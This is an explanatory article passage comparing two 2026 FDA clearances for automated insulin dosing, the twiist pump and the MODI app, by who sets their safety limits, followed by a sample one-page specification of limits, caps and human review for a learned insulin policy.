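Two US clearances from autumn 2026 divide responsibility for limits differently. One came in October, when the FDA cleared twiist, an automated insulin pump, for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin, Bellini reports. The pump was already available for type 1 diabetes, with an algorithm from Tidepool, according to MedTech Dive.

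The patient and care team choose the main settings. According to FDA's summary of DEKA Loop, the version of the controller for type 1 diabetes, they can set the target glucose range between 87 and 180 mg/dL and the glucose safety limit between 67 and 110 mg/dL. They also choose the largest single dose and the highest rate of background insulin. The permitted values may differ for type 2 diabetes.

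A clinician who chooses these settings, like one who sets a dose cap, still hasn't said how many days below 54 mg/dL she would accept. Clinicians may also loosen a setting to correct another problem. Bellini reports that raising the maximum background rate lets twiist bring high glucose down quickly. Raising that rate also weakens a cap that might have prevented a low.

In the 13-week trial behind the new clearance, time in the target glucose range rose from 57% to 73% among 307 adults, and none had severe hypoglycemia. By the 3/n rule, the true share of patients who would have severe hypoglycemia within 13 weeks could still be as high as about 1%.

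The other clearance is for MODI, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. It uses glucose sensor readings and insulin data to recommend dose changes directly to the patient. Its maker, DreaMed Diabetes (2026), says no healthcare provider has to configure the initial insulin settings or approve each change. MODI still requires a prescription, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*, and the patient decides whether to inject the recommended dose.

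DreaMed's earlier products gave clinicians a larger role. The FDA describes Advisor Pro as giving recommendations to healthcare professionals, and warns that using it with the wrong assumptions about a patient's insulin could cause harm. Innolitics notes that a later product, endo.digital, included a dose calculator for patients but required a healthcare provider to enter its initial settings.

With MODI, the manufacturer presumably sets the limits on dose changes, and FDA reviews its evidence. MODI could help patients who would otherwise wait months for an adjustment, and it doesn't depend on a busy clinician choosing good settings. But DreaMed's announcement includes no trial results. It doesn't give the largest change MODI can recommend or the glucose level at which it stops recommending more insulin. A clinician should ask for those figures before prescribing MODI and compare them with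 her own list of harms.

The iLet pump software took dosing decisions away from the clinician before MODI did. According to its FDA record, the software "autonomously determines" background, correction and meal doses, although the user announces the meals.

### A one-page specification for an insulin policy

The clinician, the engineer and the patient can fill in this page together before any learning starts. The example entries are for a patient whose current calculator leads to a severe low on 4 days in 100. Every number is a placeholder that they can replace with their own.

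| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Patient and setting | Adult with type 1 diabetes who injects insulin at meals; not pregnant and not on dialysis |
| Baseline policy | 1 unit per 10 g of carbohydrate, plus 1 unit per 50 mg/dL above 120 |
| What the policy may change | Only those two settings, within 8 to 12 g and 40 to 60 mg/dL |
| Goal | More time between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
| Limit on severe lows | No more days with a reading below 54 mg/dL than under the baseline; δ = 0.02 |
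| Limit on all lows | No more time below 70 mg/dL than under the baseline; δ = 0.01 |
| Limit on highs | Time above 180 mg/dL rises by no more than 2 percentage points; δ = 0.02 |
| Harms too rare to test | After any seizure, loss of consciousness or ketoacidosis, return to the baseline until an independent doctor has reviewed the case |
| Dose caps | Never more than 10 units at once; below 70 mg/dL, treat the low before taking a mealtime dose |
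| Missing or doubtful data | If the sensor reading is over 15 minutes old, do a finger-prick test and use the baseline |
| Records | At least 180 days, with the sensor worn at night; keep some days for a final test |
| If the learner finds no solution | Stay on the baseline; collect new days before trying again |
| Who may reject a dose | The patient, always; the clinician approves new settings before first use; the app records proposed and actual doses |
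| When to stop a supervised trial | 8 days with a severe low within the first 100 |
| Checks in routine use | The clinician reviews lows every month; return to the baseline after 4 severe low days in one month |
| Updates | Repeat the safety test before using any retrained version |
| Agreed by | Names of patient, clinician and engineer, with the date |
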